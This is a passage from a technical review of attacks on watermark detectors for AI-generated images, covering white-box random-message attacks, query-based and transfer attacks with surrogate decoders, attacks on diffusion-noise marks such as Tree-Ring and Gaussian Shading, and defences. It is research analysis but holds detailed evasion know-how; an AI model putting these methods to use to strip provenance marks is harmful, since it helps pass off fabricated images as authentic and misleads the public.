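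2. The bits decoded from the perturbed image differ from t in at most ηn places.
3. Each of these differences changes the number of matches with the provider's message by one, so the perturbed image has between T − ηn and T + ηn matches.
4. A one-sided detector misses any image with at most τn matches. This is certain to happen if T is at most (τ − η)n.

Let F(k) be the probability that n fair coins show at most k heads. The probability of evading the one-sided detector is then at least F(⌊(τ − η)n⌋), where the brackets mean rounding down. The two-sided detector also excludes a lower tail, which is as large as the upper one by symmetry, so the bound becomes

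2F(⌊(τ − η)n⌋) − 1

With n = 30 bits, a threshold τ of 0.83 and a tolerance η of 0.01, (τ − η)n is 24.6, which rounds down to 24. Of the 1,073,741,824 possible 30-bit strings, 174,437 agree with the provider's message in at least 25 places. The attack therefore evades the one-sided detector with a probability of at least 0.9998 and the two-sided detector with a probability of at least 0.9997. The tolerance of one per cent is less than one bit in 30, so the decoder has to return the target exactly, and the bound is the exact probability.

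The missing 0.0003 is also the two-sided detector's false-positive rate. The two are equal because, in the coin-toss model, an unmarked image matches the message by chance as often as a randomly drawn string does. If a provider moves the threshold to catch more attacked images, it also flags unmarked images at the same higher rate. This holds for any rule based only on which bits match. Jiang and colleagues describe 0.83 as the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, but their formula gives about 3.2 in 10,000. The lower rate would require 26 matches.

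The bound assumes that the search has succeeded and doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so an attack could satisfy the theorem and still ruin the picture. The theorem also covers only detectors that round the logits to bits. Suppose the search stops as soon as the chosen bits flip. Half of the 256 logits then lie just past zero on the wrong side, while the other half may still be far from zero on the correct side. If those all have the same size, the cosine of the angle between the logits and the message is about 0.71. For unmarked images with independent, unbiased logits, the cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A detector that measures this angle would still find the mark easily, so the attacker would have to choose target values for the logits, not just the bits, which would probably require a larger perturbation.

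### The experiment of 2023

Jiang and colleagues tested their attacks on two research schemes, HiDDeN with 30-bit messages and UDH (Universal Deep Hiding) with 256-bit messages. UDH turns a message into a QR code, converts that into a faint pattern and adds the pattern to the image. The researchers trained both schemes on 10,000 images from each of three public collections (COCO, ImageNet and Conceptual Captions) and attacked 100 marked test images from each, all at 128 by 128 pixels. Without an attack, the detectors made almost no errors of either kind at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.95 for HiDDeN and between 0.6 and 0.99 for UDH.

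Jiang and colleagues compared the random-message attack with JPEG compression, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and changes to brightness and contrast. Any of these ordinary methods can destroy a watermark if it is strong enough, so they adjusted the strength of each until its evasion rate was within one percentage point of the attack's. At these matched rates, the attack needed much smaller changes to the images. When they limited the ordinary methods to perturbations no larger than the attack's, none of the images evaded detection.

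Ordinary processing had to be severe to defeat HiDDeN. On COCO images, at a threshold of 0.83 and an evasion rate close to 1, the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 28 steps on the 0 to 255 scale for noise, 54 for JPEG, 101 for blur and 112 for brightness and contrast. This measure, the ℓ∞ norm, exaggerates the damage from a brightness change, which can alter every pixel a lot and still leave a natural-looking picture. But the attack also changed images less than ordinary processing did by the ℓ2 norm and by structural similarity, which measures how well local patterns survive, so the result doesn't depend on using the ℓ∞ norm. Jiang and colleagues also gave ordinary processing an advantage by tuning it separately for every threshold, while the attack didn't use the threshold.

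The measured evasion rates closely followed the theoretical bound. A few fell slightly below it, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the small number of test images. Steering towards a random message took a smaller perturbation than flipping every bit. The linear approximation predicts this, because about half of the bits already agree with a random target. Flipping 128 bits instead of 256 would reduce the perturbation's ℓ2 norm by a factor of √2. A larger tolerance made the perturbations smaller but lowered the evasion rate. The choice among four loss functions made little difference.

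The images were small and the schemes date from 2018 and 2020, so the perturbation sizes may not carry over to current decoders. The argument about random messages does carry over, because it doesn't depend on how anyone trained the decoder. (The same paper also evades detectors through queries alone, which is a different problem.)

### Short and long messages

The random-message bound is weaker for short messages, because the share of matching bits more often strays far from half. At a threshold of 0.6 and a tolerance of 0.01, the two-sided bound is 0.64 for 30 bits but about 0.997 for 256 bits. However, a two-sided 30-bit detector with this threshold would flag about a fifth of unmarked images, so no provider could use it. At any tolerable false-positive rate, a random target evades detection almost every time, whatever the message length.

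In the extreme case, a detector has a single yes-or-no output, as SynthID-Image does for detection. A random target would then be the wrong choice, since it would match the detector's current output half the time. The attacker instead pushes the output across the decision boundary, as in an attack on a classifier.

The encoder has to fit every bit of a message into the same faint pattern, so a longer message gives the attacker more logits to move but may also make each bit less secure. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) measures how message length affects errors under ordinary distortions, using 1,000 images and messages of 64 to 16,384 bits. Without distortion, fewer than 1 bit in 1,000 came out wrong at every length. Averaged over eight compression tests, the error rate was 35% for 64 bits, 43% for 256 bits, 48% for 1,024 bits and 49% for 16,384 bits.

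A detector that counts matches can still find evidence of the mark at an error rate of 49% if the message has enough bits. Under the coin-toss model, the average number of matches lies 2.4 standard deviations above chance for 64 and 256 bits, 1.6 for 1,024 bits and 2.2 for 16,384 bits. The total evidence seems to stay roughly the same in longer messages, spread over more bits. These figures are averages over different kinds of compression, and nobody optimised the distortions against the decoder, so they are only weak evidence of how the margins behave under attack.

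The difference matters more when someone has to read the whole message. *README* (2025) embeds 2,048-bit digital signatures with existing watermarking networks and measures the share of images from which every bit can be recovered correctly. A digital signature fails if even one bit remains wrong after error correction, so invalidating it is far easier for an attacker than hiding a mark from a detector.

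### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the reader can repair mistakes. The simplest code repeats each bit and takes a majority vote. Suppose a provider embeds 28 message bits nine times each, for 252 bits in all. A vote is wrong only if at least five of the nine copies are wrong. If compression flips each embedded bit with 10% probability, independently of the others, the whole message survives in about 97.5% of images.

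This calculation relies on the errors being scattered at random, and an attacker has no reason to scatter them. Compression at that rate flips about 25 bits in a typical image and usually does no harm, but an attacker who flips 25 bits in five groups of five reverses five bits of the message.

More sophisticated codes can repair every pattern of errors up to a certain number, but that number is limited. To repair any 64 errors, a code's encoded messages must all differ from each other in at least 129 places. By the Plotkin bound, a standard result in coding theory, fewer than 100 strings of 256 bits can all be that far apart. With 100 or more customers, some pattern of 64 or fewer errors will therefore make a message unreadable or ambiguous, although a detector with a threshold of 159 would tolerate 97 errors in the same string.

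Steering the decoder to a random string exceeds both limits, because about half of the embedded bits end up wrong. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026), which discusses image editing with diffusion models, makes the general point that codes help against moderate numbers of random flips but fail once bit accuracy approaches 50%. The discrete correction step doesn't block the gradient either, because a white-box attacker computes the loss on the logits, before correction.

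### Marks that a detector reads by inverting a diffusion model

All the attacks above rely on a trained decoder that turns pixels into logits in one pass. Some watermarks have no such decoder. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) describes semantic watermarks, which mark the random noise that a diffusion model turns into a picture and don't change the pixels afterwards. To check an image, the detector runs the generator backwards to estimate the original noise, then looks for the mark there.

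The mark can take several forms. Tree-Ring, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2023, writes a ring-shaped pattern into the Fourier transform of the noise, and its detector measures the distance between the recovered pattern and the stored one. It has no message bits, so an attacker has no bits to flip and no random message to aim at. Gaussian Shading does carry a message, which, according to *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (2026), it repeats many times. It then encrypts the copies and uses the encrypted bits to choose the noise values. In the simplest version, each bit sets the sign of one value. The detector recovers the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote over the copies, so this is the kind of repetition code described above. The PRC watermark, by Gunn and colleagues (2024), sets the signs with a pseudorandom error-correcting code instead.

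The random-message argument still applies to Gaussian Shading, even if the attacker doesn't have the encryption key. Decrypting with a stream cipher flips a fixed, secret subset of the bits. Uniformly random bits stay random after those flips, so random signs in the noise produce random votes. The attacker must produce those signs by changing pixels, which is difficult, and the repetition makes partial success almost useless. Stable Diffusion's noise has 16,384 values, enough for 64 copies of a 256-bit message. If 40% of the signs are wrong and the errors are independent, only about 5% of the message bits are wrong after the vote. To reduce the number of matching message bits to about 159, the attacker has to get roughly 48% of the signs wrong, close to the 50% expected from replacing the noise with new random noise.

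#### The long gradient path

The usual inversion method, DDIM inversion, first compresses the image into a smaller representation z₀ and then adds noise back in steps:

zₜ = aₜ · zₜ₋₁ + cₜ · N(zₜ₋₁, t)

Here N is the generator's denoising network, and aₜ and cₜ are fixed numbers. An exact reversal would apply N to zₜ, which the detector hasn't computed yet, so it uses zₜ₋₁ instead, introducing a small error at every step. With 50 steps, the gradient of the recovered noise with respect to the pixels passes through 50 runs of a large network and through the compressing network.

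This makes a direct attack slow but not impossible. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection*, measured about 7.8 seconds for one inversion on a consumer graphics card. If a backward sweep takes twice as long as a forward one, a search with 1,000 gradient steps would take six and a half hours per image. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same problem with an earlier forgery method that optimises an image through many diffusion steps.

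An attacker can shorten the path by stopping early. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, attack only the compressing network E, which comes before all the diffusion steps. To remove a mark, they solve

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(u)‖ + λ‖δ‖

where u is a plain image filled with the average value of the marked one, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises the perturbation. If the compressed representation no longer resembles that of the marked image, the later steps should lead to different noise. The attack needs neither the denoising network nor the key. Jain and colleagues used the compressing network of one version of Stable Diffusion against images from that version and from a later one, with 200 image pairs.

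The attack removed the Tree-Ring mark from 94% to 99% of the images, but with a PSNR of only about 20 decibels, a typical error of a tenth of the full brightness range, which anyone would see. Gaussian Shading was much harder to remove. On the older generator, the attack succeeded on 11% of images at 34 decibels and on 70% at 24 decibels. The success rates for the two schemes aren't directly comparable, because the Tree-Ring test would flag 1 unmarked image in 20, while the Gaussian Shading detector would flag only one in a million and was therefore easier to evade. The real gap between the schemes is probably larger than the difference in these percentages.

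Jain and colleagues attribute the gap to how much of the noise each mark occupies. Tree-Ring changes only part of it, whereas Gaussian Shading uses all of it and so leaves more signal to erase. This fits the calculation about majority votes. They also propose that each mark corresponds to a region in the space of compressed images, and that an attacker only has to move an image out of that region. They report that a linear classifier perfectly separated 1,000 images with one particular mark from 1,000 without it. This proves little on its own, because a linear rule can separate almost any 2,000 points in 16,384 dimensions, however they are labeled. Moving images along the direction found by the classifier also added or removed the mark, which is more convincing evidence.

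*Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* concludes more broadly that designers of such schemes have concentrated on preserving the noise distribution and correcting errors, and have overlooked weaknesses in the networks that compress and expand the image. An error-correcting code in the noise can repair some wrong signs, but it can't help if the compressing network outputs the representation of a different image.

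#### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap with another attack. They trained a classifier to tell marked images from unmarked ones, using 5,000 of each, and then perturbed the marked images until they fooled it. The gradient in this attack never passes through the inversion. At about 32 decibels, the Tree-Ring detector recognised only 5.94% of the images, while the Gaussian Shading detector recognised 99.80%. The marked images all belonged to one user, which should have helped the classifier learn the mark. Fooling this classifier evidently doesn't flip enough signs to defeat Gaussian Shading, but the test doesn't show what an attack on the signs themselves would achieve.

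Detection of the PRC watermark depends on the size of the noise values as well as their signs. *PGID* (2026) reports that the watermark's detector treats larger values as more reliable. This blocks attacks that flip only the signs of values near zero. In noise with a standard deviation of 1, flipping the signs of the half of the values closest to zero takes a root-mean-square change of only about 0.27 and reduces the share of matching signs to 50%. But the detector gives those values the least weight, and the larger ones still carry the mark.

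*Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) reports an attack on the PRC watermark that works better than white noise of the same ℓ2 norm. It outperformed white noise with exact inversion and with DDIM inversion, using either the original text prompt or an empty one. The attack did better when the inversion was approximate, probably because inversion errors had already used up some of the code's capacity for error correction. The paper also proposes a transformation that hides the boundaries between the encoded values, after which the attack should do no more damage than white noise.

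An evader may not need an optimised perturbation. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* describes Gaussian Shading as quite robust to changes in pixel values but "absolutely not robust" to shifts, crops and rotations. Gaussian Shading repeats its signal and takes a majority vote, which works when most copies are right, but moving the whole picture puts nearly all of them in the wrong place. In the same paper, the repetition gave it slightly more protection against regenerating the image with another model, but none against an attack that averages many marked images to estimate what they have in common.

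Liu and colleagues also ran a white-box test on their own scheme, PAI, which uses a secret key both in the initial noise and in the first few generation steps. The attacker had the generator and the statistical model behind the detector, and used gradients through the inversion to optimise a perturbation of the compressed image. PAI still attributed every image to the right user. But PAI's inversion needs the key, which the attacker lacked, so the gradients came from an inversion with a random key. The result is therefore better evidence that keeping the key secret protects PAI than that inversion is robust, and it doesn't show how PAI would fare against an attacker who also had the key.

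The long path may also become shorter for practical reasons. *FARI* (2026) replaces the many steps of inversion with a single one, so the provider needs much less computation to check an image. An attacker with white-box access would then have to send the gradient through the denoising network only once instead of 50 times.

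## Attacks without access to the decoder's weights

If a provider keeps the decoder's weights secret, an attacker can't compute its gradients by backpropagation, but can query the decoder or use a surrogate instead. Query attacks rely on the real decoder's responses, so they stop working when the provider stops answering. Transfer attacks optimise the perturbation on a surrogate without querying the real decoder, and they succeed only if the two separately trained networks react to the same changes.

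### A gradient from yes-or-no answers

A detector that outputs only "watermarked" or "not watermarked" reveals little about a clearly marked image, because no small change to the image alters the output. At the decision boundary, where the output switches, some small changes alter it and others don't, which shows an attacker which directions lead out of the marked region.

To find the boundary, the attacker needs one altered copy of the marked image that evades detection, even a badly distorted one. Blending the two images in different proportions gives a line of images, with the detector flagging the marked image at one end but not the altered copy at the other. Each query at a midpoint halves the section of the line known to contain the boundary, so ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length.

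From that point, the attacker adds B small random changes u₁ to u_B, one at a time, and records s = +1 if the detector calls the result unmarked and s = −1 if it calls it marked. The estimate is

g = (s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + s_B·u_B) / B

Near the crossing, the boundary is roughly flat, so the answer depends only on the part of each random change that points across it. Multiplying each change by s, the answer coded as +1 or −1, makes that part positive, so it remains after averaging. The parts along the boundary have random signs and mostly cancel. The average therefore points roughly along the gradient, even though the detector never outputs a numerical score.

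The estimate is noisy in high dimensions. If the entries of each u follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 before scaling down, the useful part of g has an average length of √(2/π), or about 0.8, and the noise has a length of about √(d/B), where d is the number of pixel values. For a 128 by 128 pixel colour image, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is about 0.02 after 30 queries, 0.11 after 1,000 and 0.62 after 49,152, which is one query per pixel value.

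HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, is an attack on classifiers. It estimates a direction at the decision boundary, takes a step in that direction, moves back towards the original image until it meets the boundary again, and repeats.

The decision boundary of a detector that counts matching bits consists of many pieces. At a typical point on the boundary, one logit is zero and decides whether the count reaches the threshold. Very small random changes to the image reveal the gradient of only that logit, while larger ones mix the effects of all the logits near zero. A 256-bit message allows far more pieces than a 30-bit message, so the useful direction changes more often as the attack alters the image.

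### Sensitivity attacks on early watermark detectors

Watermarking researchers knew about this weakness before learned decoders existed. In the late 1990s, film studios and electronics companies were considering putting watermark detectors in consumer video players, which would have let anyone who bought a player test images at home. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described how an attacker could exploit this, and the method became known as the sensitivity attack.

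The detectors of that time typically compared a weighted sum of the pixel values, called a correlation, with a threshold. The attacker first degrades a marked image until the detector can barely find the mark, then changes one pixel at a time and measures how much change flips the detector's answer. A pixel with a large weight needs only a small change. After testing every pixel, the attacker can work out the weights and use them to remove the mark with the least damage to the picture.

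Linnartz and Marten van Dijk analysed the attack in 1998 and found that the attacker learns at most one bit about the watermark from each answer. Even so, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

An attacker has to start again with each image when the decoder is learned, because the gradient of a neural network varies from image to image. Correlation detectors are easier to attack in this respect because their boundary is a single flat surface. An attacker who has found its direction once can remove the same mark from every other image without further queries.

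Detectors that look for the mark in a diffusion model's initial noise have flatter boundaries, which a recent attack exploits much as the sensitivity attack did. The PRC watermark stores its code in the signs of the noise values, so its boundary is easy to describe, and one proposed defence hides that boundary behind a secret linear transformation. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proposes to recover the transformation with random noise. The attacker first adjusts the noise level until a marked sample only rarely evades detection. For a detector that tolerates a share τ of wrong signs, this level is proportional to tan(πτ), because noise of standard deviation σ reverses the sign of a normally distributed value of standard deviation 1 with probability arctan(σ)/π. The rare noise samples that cross the boundary must have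 a large component in the direction across it, so they reveal that direction better than typical samples would.

### What thirty queries achieved

Jiang and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump to watermark detectors. The original method starts from a blend of the image and random noise, which may be far from the watermarked image. Their version starts from a JPEG-compressed copy of the watermarked image, increasing the compression until the copy evades detection. It also stops early if the perturbation begins to grow.

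On COCO photographs marked with HiDDeN, at a threshold of 0.83, the attack was limited to 30 queries per image. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.032 of the pixel range, or about 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Ordinary processing needed changes of between 0.109 and 0.439, by the same measure, to reach an evasion rate close to 1. Allowing more queries, up to the usual 2,000, reduced the attack's perturbation further.

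The search never accepts an image that the detector flags, so the attack always evades the detector, and the only finding is the size of the perturbation. The comparison somewhat favours the attack, because Jiang and colleagues set ordinary processing to one strength for all images, strong enough for nearly the hardest of them, while the query attack adapts to each image. After 30 random changes, the estimated gradient has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the true gradient, so it can't have contributed much at this budget. The starting image and the search along the line probably account for most of the early gain, which means that even a crude use of the detector's answers helps an attacker a lot.

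The choice of starting image mattered for UDH's 256-bit messages, where the adapted attack needed much smaller perturbations than plain HopSkipJump. The two attacks did about equally well on HiDDeN's 30-bit messages, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a detector with fewer bits having a simpler boundary.

At a high threshold such as 0.9, the query attack produced smaller perturbations than the white-box attack that steers the decoder towards a random message, because it has to change fewer bits. For example, a 30-bit detector with a threshold of 0.83 flags images with at least 25 matching bits, so a perfectly decoded image has to lose 6 bits to escape detection, while a random message differs from the true one in about 15. At a threshold of 0.6, the boundary is further away, and the query attack needed larger perturbations than the white-box attack. Adding a lower threshold to catch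 reversed messages made little difference, since the search stops at the upper one.

An attacker who stops at the boundary leaves evidence of the watermark. An image with 24 matches out of 30 evades this detector, but only about 7 in 10,000 unmarked images match in 24 or more places by chance, so a provider that later examines the image with a lower threshold would still have good reason to suspect it. The random-message attack removes this evidence too.

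### Limiting and watching the queries

The obvious defence is to limit the number of queries, but a limit low enough to stop an attack that works with 30 queries would be too low for a newsroom or a social network, which needs to check far more images. Attackers can also open several accounts. They may not need an official checking service, either. Jiang and colleagues point out that someone can upload a picture to a platform that blocks marked images and see whether it appears, although each answer then takes longer.

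Query limits work better against attacks on many images than against attacks on one, because each image needs its own queries. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an attacker may care about only one image, such as a fake picture of a public figure, and can make many queries for it.

A provider can also make the answers less informative. Linnartz and van Dijk proposed a detector that decides at random when an image lies close to the threshold. An attacker can counter this by averaging over more queries. If an answer near the threshold is right with probability p, the useful part of the estimate is multiplied by 2p − 1 while the noise stays the same. The attacker then needs 1/(2p − 1)² times as many queries, or 25 times as many for p = 0.6. The randomness also affects honest users whose images lie near the threshold, for example after heavy compression.

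A defender can also look for traces of an attacker's search. *Fraternal Twins* (2017), which compares attacks on machine learning with attacks on watermarks, tested a one-class model alongside a watermark detector. Such a model learns what ordinary inputs look like and treats anything too far from them as an attack. An attacker who doesn't know the detector's boundary has to start at an arbitrary point on it, and images there tend to look unusual.

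The result depended heavily on how strict the one-class model was. At moderate strictness, the attack produced a visibly damaged picture in which the detector still found the watermark. When the model was looser, the attacker's queries passed as ordinary inputs, and the attack again removed the watermark at high visual quality. When the model was very strict, the search settled on its boundary instead of the detector's, so the defence had given the attacker a new boundary to exploit. The same work also considers borrowing in the other direction, from watermarking to machine learning. An attacker who wants to copy a decision tree has to place many queries in a narrow margin around its boundaries, and a provider can watch that margin.

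The most distinctive feature of these attacks is a long series of nearly identical images, which a defence misses if it examines each image separately. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed that a classifier's owner store a compact record of each user's recent queries and flag accounts whose queries are too similar. Attackers can spread the series over several accounts or make consecutive queries less alike. In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues defeated several defences of this type with attacks that used rejections to determine how similar two queries could be without being rejected. These experiments concerned classifiers. With watermark detectors, such a defence could also flag honest users, who submit near-duplicates because the same viral picture circulates in many crops and compressions.

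### When two decoders are similar

An attacker who receives no output from the target decoder can train a surrogate by following the published recipes, which are easy to follow. However, a second HiDDeN network trained the same way on similar photographs is not necessarily a good stand-in for the first. Jiang and colleagues tried this attack in 2023 with one surrogate decoder and the random-message objective. Some images evaded the real detector at high thresholds, but the evasion rate fell to zero as the threshold came down.

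To explain the failure, they define the similarity of two decoders. A surrogate S and a target T are (β, γ)-similar if, for a marked image x drawn at random, the two decoded messages agree in at least a share β of their bits with probability at least γ:

P(BA(S(x), T(x)) ≥ β) ≥ γ

Suppose the attack brings the surrogate's output to within a tolerance η of a random message. The probability of evading a one-sided detector with threshold τ is then at least

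γ · F(⌊(τ + β − η − 1)n⌋)

where F is again the distribution of heads among n fair coins. With 30 bits, a threshold of 0.83 and a tolerance of 0.01, two decoders that always agree on 90% of their bits guarantee evasion with a probability of at least 0.99. Two decoders that agree on only half guarantee no more than 0.02.

Decoders from separate training runs should agree on only about half of the bits. HiDDeN trains on random messages, so nothing in the training ties a particular bit to a particular pattern in the image. Swapping the first and second bits, or exchanging 0 and 1 for one bit, leaves every training penalty the same if the change is made in both the encoder and the decoder. For 30 bits there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ such relabellings, and which one a network learns depends on its random starting weights.

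Low similarity between the surrogate and the target, in the sense of the definition, makes the guarantee useless, but it doesn't by itself make the attack fail. A surrogate could react to exactly the same pixel patterns as the target and differ only in labelling, returning the bits in another order with some of them reversed. Its messages would agree with the target's on about half of the bits. Yet a perturbation that gives the surrogate a random message would give the target a random message too, and evade it just as well as a white-box attack.

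The two networks must therefore also react to different patterns. In 49,152 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.0045, so a perturbation optimised for the surrogate acts on the target much like random noise, to which the decoder is robust. The bound has a related weakness because it measures agreement on randomly drawn marked images. The attack uses an image optimised against one of the two decoders, and they are most likely to disagree on such images.

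### Many surrogates

A perturbation that fools dozens of different surrogate decoders is more likely to exploit something they share than a peculiarity of one surrogate. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*. They trained up to 100 surrogates, each on a different random resample of the same image collection, and then searched for a single perturbation that fools all of them.

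Hu and colleagues first combined the surrogates by computing a separate perturbation for each and taking the mean or median. This failed to evade the target, probably because averaging shrinks each surrogate's pattern to a small fraction of its strength. Their successful method optimises a single perturbation, within a fixed budget, to minimise the average loss over all surrogates.

They also compared three goals for the surrogates' messages: a different random message for each, the same random message for all, and the reverse of the message each surrogate decoded before the attack. Reversal needed the fewest surrogates and the smallest changes. A random message may require flipping bits that are hard to change, while a search that aims for reversal and stops partway flips the easiest bits first. The search has to stop early because a fully reversed message would trigger a two-sided detector.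 When the search ran too long, adding surrogates first raised the evasion rate and then lowered it.

The experiments gave the attacker few advantages. Hu and colleagues trained the surrogates on images made by DALL-E 2 and the targets on images from Stable Diffusion or Midjourney. All surrogates in the main tests were plain convolutional HiDDeN networks with 30-bit messages. Some targets used a ResNet, a deeper architecture with shortcut connections, or messages of other lengths. The attacks were tested on 1,000 images per dataset against a two-sided detector.

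| Target decoder | Surrogates | Evasion rate | Average largest change (share of pixel range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 30 bits | 40 | 100% | 0.09 |
| ResNet, 30 bits | 40 | 85% | 0.08 |
| ResNet, 30 bits | 60 | 100% | 0.14 |
| ResNet, 64 bits | 100 | 85% | 0.15 |

With 100 surrogate decoders, the evasion rate exceeded 85% for every architecture and message length tested. Earlier transfer attacks, including the one with a single surrogate, mostly had evasion rates of 0%. Ordinary image processing had to change images much more to reach the same evasion rates.

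The perturbations are large by the standards of white-box attacks. A change of 0.14 means at least one pixel value moved by 36 steps out of 255. If every value had moved that far, the PSNR would be only 17 decibels and the damage would be obvious. The average structural similarity stayed above 0.92 even with a budget of 0.25, so most values evidently changed less. A careful viewer might still notice the changes.

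In a linear model, attacking more surrogates requires a larger change to the image. If 100 surrogates had 30 logits each and all their weight vectors were orthogonal, moving all 3,000 logits would take an ℓ2 change 10 times as large as moving those of one surrogate. The change can be smaller if the decoders share directions, and these shared directions are also likely to affect the target. The size of the change can't fully explain the attack's success, since Gaussian noise with a standard deviation above 0.1 left the evasion rate against a ResNet decoder close to zero.

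#### The bounds and their assumptions

Hu and colleagues also derive bounds on how many of the target's bits still match after the attack. Let β be the probability that the target decodes a given bit correctly before the attack and p the probability that the attack flips it. The probability of a match after the attack lies between max(β − p, 0) and 1 − |p + β − 1|. For β = 0.99 and p = 0.5, the range is 0.49 to 0.51, which is what an evader wants. For p = 0.9, the range is 0.09 to 0.11, which is low enough for a two-sided detector to flag.

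The result depends on p, which is calculated from the surrogates. Let q be the probability that the attack flips a surrogate's bit, c the probability that the target's bit flips when the surrogate's does, and c′ the probability that it flips when the surrogate's doesn't. The target's bit then flips with overall probability e = cq + c′(1 − q). With many surrogates, p is e multiplied by c/e for each surrogate whose bit flipped and by c′/e for each one whose bit didn't.

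The derivation assumes that each bit of the target's output depends only on the bits in the same position in the surrogates' outputs. It also assumes that the surrogates' outputs are independent of one another, both unconditionally and given the target's output. Hu and colleagues tested 100 pairs of surrogates for independence and concluded that it roughly holds.

These assumptions are hard to accept together. Separate training runs assign bits to positions arbitrarily, so there is no reason for a surrogate's third bit to matter only to the target's third bit. The two independence assumptions also conflict when applied to flips, as they are in the product. If the flips of two surrogates each correlate with the target's flips, and nothing else connects the surrogates, they must correlate with each other. With q = 0.7, c = 0.55 and c′ = 0.4, the product gives p = 1.09 when nine surrogates all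 flip, so the formula has to cap the result at 1 and turns very weak evidence from each surrogate into certainty far too quickly.

The measured bit accuracies generally fell within the bounds, with a few exceptions that Hu and colleagues attribute to estimating the probabilities from only 1,000 images. The experiments are still much better evidence for the attack than the theory is. An attacker couldn't calculate the bounds in advance, because c and c′ require the target's outputs, and for a 64-bit target and 30-bit surrogates, the bounds don't cover the remaining 34 bits.

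#### How different the target may be

In a further test, half of the surrogates were HiDDeN networks and half were StegaStamp networks. With 100 surrogates, the attack evaded all five target schemes at rates above 77%. The targets were HiDDeN, StegaStamp, a smoothed version of each that is certified against small perturbations, and Stable Signature. These targets cover only the two families used as surrogates, because Stable Signature trains its decoder with the HiDDeN recipe.

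The attack also worked against the hand-designed watermark of early Stable Diffusion versions, though it needed more surrogates. That watermark is a weak test because moderate JPEG compression alone destroys it. Hu and colleagues say they don't know how well the attack would work against an entirely new method, and suggest that providers could design one and keep it confidential. The attacker has to train the surrogates only once, and optimising one image took about three minutes on a single graphics card.

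### Surrogate classifiers and shared components

A surrogate doesn't have to decode messages. An attacker can also use an ordinary classifier that tells marked images from unmarked ones, as Liu and colleagues did against Tree-Ring. An, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *WAVES*, a benchmark of 26 attacks, tested this against Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp. They trained the classifier in three settings:

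- marked and unmarked images from the same generator, which an attacker can rarely obtain from a commercial service
- marked images from the generator and ordinary photographs
- images that carry the marks of two different users, with no unmarked images at all

The attack worked against Tree-Ring with unmarked images from the same generator and with two users' marks. The detector, set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, found only about half of the attacked images on average over the tested strengths. The attack failed completely when the unmarked examples were ordinary photographs, apparently because the classifier had learned to tell generated pictures from photographs, which is easier than finding the watermark. All three settings failed against Stable Signature and StegaStamp, whose detectors still found at least 99.8% of the images.

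The classifiers were often highly accurate, but an accurate classifier doesn't necessarily use the same evidence as the real detector. An and colleagues found that even the successful attacks on Tree-Ring removed the watermark by disturbing the image's whole compressed representation, without locating the watermark itself. The same attacks couldn't add a Tree-Ring watermark to a clean image, since that requires the precise pattern.

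Tree-Ring's detector first compresses the image with an autoencoder, and many generators use a public one. In *A Crack in the Bark*, Lin and Juarez (2025) tested how much access to this autoencoder helps an attacker. They trained surrogate classifiers on 7,000 Tree-Ring images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 7,000 ordinary photographs, the setting that had failed in *WAVES*. Most of the classifiers took autoencoder-compressed images as input, and the attack then changed the compressed representation and decoded it back into an image. The table gives the share of watermarked images that the real detector still found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

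| What the surrogate classifier received | Marked images still detected |
|---|---|
| No attack | 96.8% |
| Pixels | 48.5% |
| Output of an autoencoder with a different architecture | 48.6% |
| Output of an autoencoder fine-tuned from the target's | 12.5% |
| Output of the target's own autoencoder | 3.9% |

Transfer improved when the surrogate's autoencoder was closer to the target's, and an unrelated autoencoder was no better than none. The detector still found 48% of the images from a generator that has no autoencoder. The surrogates' accuracy can't explain these differences, because the classifier trained on pixels reached 99.5% on held-out images, slightly more than the 98.5% reached by the classifier that used the target's autoencoder.

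The result for pixels conflicts with *WAVES*, in which An and colleagues found that the corresponding attack had no effect. Lin and Juarez trained their surrogate network from scratch, while An and colleagues fine-tuned one that already recognised everyday objects. Lin and Juarez suspect that the fine-tuned network kept relying on the broad features it had used to recognise those objects. If so, a failed transfer attack may only mean that the attacker chose a poor surrogate.

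Lin and Juarez suggest that providers train a private autoencoder, although this gives up the savings that make public ones attractive. They also propose limiting how many images the generator produces with any one watermarking key, which leaves an attacker with fewer training examples.

### What carries over from classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that perturbations made for one classifier often fool another with different weights or training data. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe would explain this, because what counts as a cat doesn't depend on the classifier, and so every classifier has to learn roughly the same task.

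Watermark decoders lack this common reference. An encoder and its decoder learn a code together, and another pair can learn a different one that works equally well. This is why a single surrogate did badly against HiDDeN, though one is often enough against a classifier. The codes still can't be completely unrelated, because each has to be nearly invisible and survive the same compression, blurring and cropping, which rules out many patterns. These constraints may explain what the surrogates of Hu and colleagues shared with their targets. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap directly.

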